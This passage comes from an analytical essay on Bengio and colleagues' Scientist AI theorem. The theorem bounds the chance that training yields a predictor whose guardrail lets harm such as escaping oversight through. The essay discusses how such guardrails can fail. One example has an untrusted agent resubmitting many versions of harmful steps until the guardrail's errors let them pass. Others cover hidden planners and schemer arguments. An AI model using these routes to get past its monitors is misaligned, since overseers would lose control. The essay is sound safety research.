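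A predictor also gets much more detailed feedback than a game-playing agent. CoinRun gives a single reward at the end of a successful level, whereas log loss scores the predictor's probability for every token and penalises confident errors without limit. A wrong criterion may therefore be less likely to persist in a predictor. But Langosco and colleagues note that goals and abilities are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a network learns from correct answers. If a predictor gives a failing bank a low probability of failure, we can't tell from that answer alone whether it lacks knowledge or has the wrong criterion.

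The evidence from language models is thin, and both examples below involve models trained beyond pure prediction. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human ratings, competently answered questions its developers didn't intend it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* mentions a conjecture that the model may have learned too broad a goal of being helpful. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* points out that further training made GPT-4's probabilities less accurate on a standard test, but adds that this doesn't confirm goal-seeking.

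Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success by changing which levels the agents trained on. Their best method kept returning to the levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score, and made edited copies of them. It prevented most of the misgeneralization even when the difference showed up in only one level in 100,000. But it relied on a program that computed the best possible score for every maze. A developer who wanted to do the same for a guardrail would need reliable answers to the rare questions on which accuracy and its proxies disagree, and there are no records to provide those answers for harms that have never happened.

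## Can training be shown to avoid dangerous intermediate predictors?

Even without knowing what a half-trained predictor aims at, a developer might be able to show that it is very unlikely to be harmful. Bengio and colleagues try to show this for Scientist AI in their 2026 paper. They first argue that a fully trained predictor would be safe, then bound the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any given step. The theorem that gives this bound is short, and nearly all of the difficulty lies in its premises.

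### What counts as dangerous

The developers choose a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before the surrounding software releases an answer, it queries the predictor for the probability of H if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If release would raise the estimated log-odds of H by a threshold α or more, the software withholds the answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would, but also a 30 per cent chance that releasing this number would cause harm, so the user gets no answer.

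A predictor is dangerous if this guardrail, running on the predictor's own estimates, still lets too much harm through. Let γ_Q be the policy that results from applying the guardrail to predictor Q. The predictor's risk is

a_H(Q) = max[0, logit P_n(H | deploy γ_Q) − logit P_n(H | withhold everything)]

where logit p = ln[p/(1 − p)] is the log-odds and P_n is the Bayesian posterior. Q is dangerous if its risk exceeds a limit, A_safe, that the developers set. Suppose H has a probability of 0.1 per cent if the system answers nothing and 1 per cent if the developers deploy it. The risk is then 2.3. A limit of 1 would let the probability rise only to about 0.27 per cent.

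The definition concerns effects, so we can apply it without deciding whether the predictor contains a search or counts as an agent. A reader of the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues objected that calling a network non-agentic tells us little about it, because people can use the same outputs as forecasts or as moves, as they can with Leela. The definition avoids this problem, but it takes its probabilities from the posterior, so a predictor that shares the posterior's mistakes counts as safe.

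### Safety in the limit

If the predictor converges to the posterior, its risk should converge to the posterior's risk:

a_H(Q_t) → a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe as t → ∞

Here Q_t is the predictor after t training steps. The convergence depends on the predictor becoming accurate. The inequality is a separate assumption that the guardrail works well enough when run on the posterior itself. Bengio and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't follow from the guardrail's rule, because the effects of many individually acceptable releases could add up. Suppose α is 0.01 and each of 10,000 answers raises the log-odds of H by 0.001. The guardrail releases them all. If the increases add, they total 10, which would raise a probability of 0.1 per cent to about 96 per cent. A developer could instead divide a fixed risk budget among the answers, but would first have to show how the individual risks combine.

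The limit result doesn't establish how much training is enough. It also assumes convergence only on most deployment queries, so after any finite amount of training the predictor may still be badly overconfident on rare ones.

### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues base their claims about earlier training steps on consequence-invariant training, which forbids rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers, whether through the loss, the weight updates or the choice of checkpoint. The predictor may still learn to forecast these effects, as long as its training score depends only on how closely it matches the posterior.

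The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses a symmetry called a shuffle, which relabels future events without changing the past or any prior probability. For example, a shuffle could swap heads and tails in all future tosses of a fair coin. Training is consequence-invariant if an update from any predictor to another is exactly as probable as the update between their shuffled versions.

For example, suppose a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and its probability of stepping right equals the published forecast of that probability whenever the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is correct, so a predictor could steer the marker towards 5 by forecasting 3/4 when the marker is to the left of 5 and 1/4 when it is to the right. Swapping left and right gives a predictor that steers towards −5, and consequence-invariant training can't favour either predictor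 over the other. However, a predictor that steers towards 0 is its own mirror image, so this symmetry doesn't rule it out.

Bengio and colleagues require the training process to be symmetric, but not every predictor it produces, because an intermediate predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. Symmetry therefore doesn't rule out a training process that produces both kinds of steering equally often. If a harmful event had only one mirror image, symmetry would still allow training to produce a predictor that steers toward it half the time. The protection is stronger when an event has many equally probable counterparts, but how many a real catastrophe has is an open question.

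The formal requirement is also hard to check from a predictor's behaviour. A practical way to meet the informal requirement is to train explanations of past data separately from forecasts, and to stop errors in the forecasts from changing the explanations. Nobody has shown whether this also satisfies the formal requirement.

### The bound at every step

The theorem compares predictors within a loss band, the set of all predictors whose training loss falls in the same narrow interval. It uses two numbers. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band among randomly initialized networks. C_bad limits the factor by which training raises that share, in any band and at any step. The theorem states that, for every t,

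Pr(Q_t is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof conditions on the predictor's loss band at step t. Given that band, the probability that the predictor is dangerous is at most C_bad times the share of predictors in the band that are dangerous at initialization, and that share is at most R_shell. Averaging over the bands therefore gives a probability of at most C_bad × R_shell. For example, if at most one random predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a million.

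If C_bad is as large as 1/R_shell, the bound is 1 and gives no information. The safety case therefore depends on the sizes of the two numbers, which Bengio and colleagues argue are small but don't compute. Developers can't make R_shell small just by setting a strict standard, because lowering A_safe puts more predictors in the dangerous set. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, calls the chance of a dangerous system "extremely small" under stated conditions, and adds that the argument is not an absolute guarantee.

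Multiplying the worst share by the worst factor can also make the bound much looser than necessary. Suppose one random predictor in 1,000 is dangerous in a high-loss band, where training leaves the share unchanged. In a low-loss band, the share is one in a billion, and training multiplies it by 10,000. The theorem multiplies 1 in 1,000 by 10,000 and gives a bound of 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. An appendix to the paper therefore bounds each band separately. In this example, that gives 0.001 while training is in the high-loss band and 0.00001 once it reaches the low-loss band.

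The bound applies to each training step separately. Over a run of 143,000 steps, the length of Pythia's, a bound of one in a million per step would allow up to a 14 per cent chance that the predictor is dangerous at some point. This matters little if the developers decide in advance which checkpoint to deploy, since the framework counts only harm from deployment. But if they pick the best of 100 checkpoints by some score, the guarantee for that checkpoint could be 100 times weaker.

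Both numbers also depend on where training starts. Bengio and colleagues specify that the predictor does not start from an existing language model. If a developer started from one to save computation, the initial networks would already contain whatever that model had learned about pursuing goals, and it would be harder to argue that R_shell is small.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues answer the worry about learned optimizers by arguing that the cause of a predictor's errors doesn't matter. The errors might come from an optimizer, from ordinary imprecision, or from giving too much weight to a hidden strategic actor as an explanation of the data. In each case, serious harm requires the predictor to underestimate danger on many particular queries while remaining accurate enough elsewhere to stay in its loss band. They argue that few predictors in any band have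 this pattern of errors, and that nothing in training steers the predictor towards them.

The reply is meant for harms that a single mistake is unlikely to cause. For example, suppose the guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. If harming each user takes 100 manipulative replies, the guardrail has to wrongly approve 10,000 replies for H to occur. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues stress that the 1 per cent is illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence.

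Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argued that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. (ELK, eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned.) The 2026 theorem depends on the stronger claim that dangerous predictors are rare even among those with the same loss.

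### The geometry in two cases

The appendix supports this claim with a geometric model. It represents a predictor's errors as an arrow from the posterior to the predictor, in a space with one dimension for each query. Predictors in the same band have about the same total error, so their arrows have about the same length and end near the surface of a sphere. The simplest version of the model treats every direction as equally likely.

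Let d be the number of dimensions and m the number that matter for the harm. On average, a share m/d of an arrow's squared length lies in the harm-related dimensions. The model assumes that a predictor is dangerous only if this share reaches some higher threshold v. The probability of that is at most

exp[−(d/2) × D(v‖m/d)]

where D(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities a and b.

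If 10 of 1,000 dimensions are related to the harm, the average share is 0.01. For a threshold of 0.1, D is 0.1 ln 10 + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99), or 0.1445. Multiplying D by 500 gives 72.2, and e^−72.2 is about 4 × 10^−32.

With 20 dimensions, 2 of them related to the harm, the average share is 0.1. For a threshold of 0.3, D is 0.3 ln 3 + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9), or 0.1537. Multiplying by 10 gives 1.54, so the bound is e^−1.54, or about 0.2. The exact probability is 0.7^9, or 4 per cent. The bound overstates this by a factor of about five, but even the exact probability is far too high for a catastrophe.

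| Dimensions | Harm-related dimensions | Average share | Threshold | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 4 × 10^−32 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 3 × 10^−5 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

As the middle row shows, a larger typical share of harm-related error can weaken the bound enormously, even when the number of dimensions stays the same.

Bengio and colleagues take the number of dimensions to be roughly the number of possible queries, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 queries of 20 tokens. But a real network can't vary all of its answers independently. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights, so the predictors it can represent vary in at most 70 billion dimensions. That would still be enough for their argument if every direction were equally likely.

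The full version of the bound drops that assumption and adds three corrections. Within a band B, the probability of a dangerous predictor at step t is at most

exp[K_B(t) + K_μ + ln N_H − dΨ]

The term dΨ is the rarity due to the geometry, which is 72.2 in the first case. N_H is the number of error patterns that could lead to the harm. K_μ measures how far random initialization favours dangerous predictors compared with a neutral distribution over the band, and K_B(t) measures how much training can add to that. Once the three corrections add up to 72.2, the bound reaches 1.

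Bengio and colleagues expect K_B(t) and ln N_H to grow with the number of harm-related dimensions, not the total number of dimensions. In the first case there are 10 harm-related dimensions, so corrections of 7.2 per dimension would cancel the whole bound. Each correction of that size would make dangerous predictors about 1,400 times more likely. Whether real corrections are smaller depends on constants that nobody has estimated.

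### One routine, many errors

Critics of Scientist AI have mostly addressed earlier versions of the proposal, so the main objections to the theorem's premises are untested arguments. The most important objection is about coordination between a predictor's answers. Assuming that all directions on the sphere are equally likely treats these answers as almost independent, but a network computes them with shared weights.

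Suppose one predictor in a million in some band judges the chatbot's replies with a single routine that checks for reassuring language. If this routine approves all 10,000 manipulative replies, the share of dangerous predictors in the band is at least one in a million. The figure of 10^−20,000 is far lower because it treats the 10,000 approvals as independent accidents, when here a single routine produces them all.

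The number of extra bits needed to specify such a routine depends on what the network already contains. If the compression argument is right, a good predictor of people may already have general machinery for evaluating plans. Suppose redirecting this machinery takes 50 extra bits, and each extra bit halves the share of networks that have the change. About one predictor in 10^15 would then be dangerous. With 20 extra bits, about one in a million would be. These numbers are invented, but the share doesn't depend on whether the routine affects 100 answers or 10,000 in either case.

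The objection is weaker when the routine has to err very selectively. A routine that approves everything reassuring would also make mistakes on ordinary safety questions, which would raise its loss and give training something to correct. To avoid this, it would have to distinguish the queries that matter for the harm from similar ones in training, which takes more bits.

Bengio and colleagues concede a related weakness involving flat directions in the space of predictors, along which a predictor can move a long way with little change in loss. These directions account for much of a band's volume. If harm-related errors lie along them, dangerous predictors may be far more common than the geometric model implies, and the exponent can collapse. To make such errors affect the loss, Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety queries a minimum weight. This minimum applies to safety queries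 as a group, so a rare kind could still have almost no effect on the loss.

Counting possible predictors also has a more general problem. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticises a pessimistic counting argument that training will probably produce schemers (systems that behave well in training for the sake of later goals) because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. The essay replies that a count with the same structure would show that networks always memorise their training data and fail on everything else, which is false.

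The same reply applies to an optimistic count. Suppose a network has learned the answers to 500 out of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Only one of the 2^500 ways to answer the other 500 is completely right, yet networks often do well on questions they haven't seen. Bengio and colleagues partly avoid this objection because their theorem weights predictors by how likely random initialization is to produce them. But a distribution that favours simple rules that generalize well may also favour simple routines whose mistakes generalize.

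### Errors that line up without a plan

A predictor can also err consistently in one direction because it hasn't yet learned something. Imagine a predictor that has learned a lot of chemistry but not what happens when people read its answers. It gives the same probability of harm whether the guardrail releases an answer or withholds it. The predicted increase in harm from releasing an answer is therefore zero, so the guardrail releases everything, including recipes for toxins. This predictor makes the same mistake on every dangerous query, even though it contains no search and has no aim.

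This predictor still meets the definition of dangerous if the released answers contribute enough to H. Predictors like it may not be rare partway through training, since networks tend to learn averages before details. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting the network with probabilities near 50 per cent, because approving something harmful might require a very low estimate of harm. That would help a guardrail that checks the absolute probability of harm, but not one that checks the difference between two estimates, because two estimates of 50 per cent differ by zero.

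This sort of failure is much easier to catch than a selective one, because the predictor would also give wrong answers to ordinary test questions about the effects of publishing toxin recipes. Developers could refuse to deploy it until it answered them correctly. The minimum weight on safety queries should help it learn the missing facts sooner.

The coordination can also come from outside the predictor, from an untrusted agent that searches for the predictor's scattered mistakes. Suppose the guardrail checks the agent's actions and wrongly approves 1 per cent of the harmful ones, at random, and the agent has a plan with 100 harmful steps. If the agent submits each step once, the chance that all of them pass is 10^−200. If it can submit 1,000 versions of each step, and the errors on different versions are independent, the chance that at least one version of every step passes is more than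 99 per cent. A strict limit on repeated attempts would reduce this risk. Bengio and colleagues' theorem does not cover adversarial queries or the safety of agentic systems built around the predictor.

### Could useful search make dangerous predictors more common?

The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training has no direct signal favouring dangerous predictors. Training can still favour one predictor over another with the same loss, because it also depends on features such as the size of the gradient. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors would become more common only if such features happened to correlate with danger.

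But the correlation might not be a coincidence. Suppose that one random predictor in a trillion in some loss band contains a capable planner, that one planner in 1,000 is dangerous, and that no other predictor in the band is. The dangerous share among random predictors is then 10^−15. Suppose also that planning makes it easier for a network to reach this loss, so that half of the trained predictors in the band contain planners. The dangerous share rises to 1 in 2,000, even though training rewarded only accurate prediction, and C_bad has to be at least 500 billion.

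The weakest part of this example is the assumption that one planner in 1,000 is dangerous. The true share could be far smaller, since ordinary prediction training gives no advantage to a search for outcomes. But anyone arguing that it is small has to consider what planners inside predictors aim at, and the reply about inner optimizers was supposed to make that question unnecessary.

Developers might also be tempted to relax consequence-invariance to make the system more capable. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which criticises the earlier design, argues that actively seeking information is the best way to do science and that a system that can't do this will always lag behind its competitors. Bengio and colleagues answer this kind of objection by putting the search for information in separate software that people can audit. The software may run experiments or query databases to reduce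 the predictor's error on the current question, and the results reach the predictor only as evidence. If a trained component chooses which tools to use, it should be judged by how much it improves the predictor's score on its training objective, not by its effects in the world.

They add that training the predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the selection for consequences that the design is supposed to exclude. A developer who gave the predictor agency this way could no longer rely on the bound.

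### Testing the premises

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises an earlier theorem by Bengio and collaborators, which bounds the probability of harm provided that the true theory of the world is among those the system considers. The essay argues that checking this condition is equivalent to solving the safety problem the bound was supposed to address. A similar worry applies to the 2026 theorem, which the essay doesn't discuss, because the condition that training doesn't strongly favour dangerous predictors is already close to the conclusion that it rarely produces them. The argument is still useful if researchers can estimate the two factors separately.

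R_shell is hard to estimate because random networks almost never have a low loss. A predictor that answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random has a probability of 2^−1,000, or about 10^−301, of getting them all right. Nobody can find low-loss predictors by sampling random networks, let alone measure what share of them is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to sample rare energy levels, or using a noisy form of gradient descent to explore a band.

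One proposed way to refute the claim is to train predictors from many random starts and search adversarially for dangerous ones in narrow loss bands, especially those where training tends to end. Finding many would show that R_shell isn't small, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is. For example, if 1,000 independent runs produced no dangerous predictor, the true rate among trained predictors could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

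Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the effect of training by comparing predictors with matched loss. Researchers would check whether gradients, remaining errors, the curvature of the loss, the optimizer's internal state or anything else that training responds to can identify the dangerous predictors in a band. If one predictor in a million is dangerous overall, but one in 1,000 is dangerous among those with unusually high curvature, then K_B(t) is at least ln 1,000, or 6.9. Training that produced only these high-curvature predictors would make dangerous predictors 1,000 times more common.

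K_B(t) describes the worst case, and Bengio and colleagues note that the actual increase depends on how far training moves towards the relevant features. A strong link between a feature and danger would therefore be a warning, but it wouldn't prove that training produces dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that adding noise to training might dilute an accidental concentration of dangerous predictors, though nobody has measured the effect.

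The diagnostic needs a harmless stand-in for danger. Researchers could, for instance, plant a fictional hazard in the training data of small predictors and count a predictor as dangerous if it consistently underestimates that hazard. Testing the objection about shared routines would require some of these predictors to contain a working search. If all of them relied on separate narrow rules, their errors might be close to independent, and the diagnostic could give a reassuring result that would not carry over to a predictor that plans.
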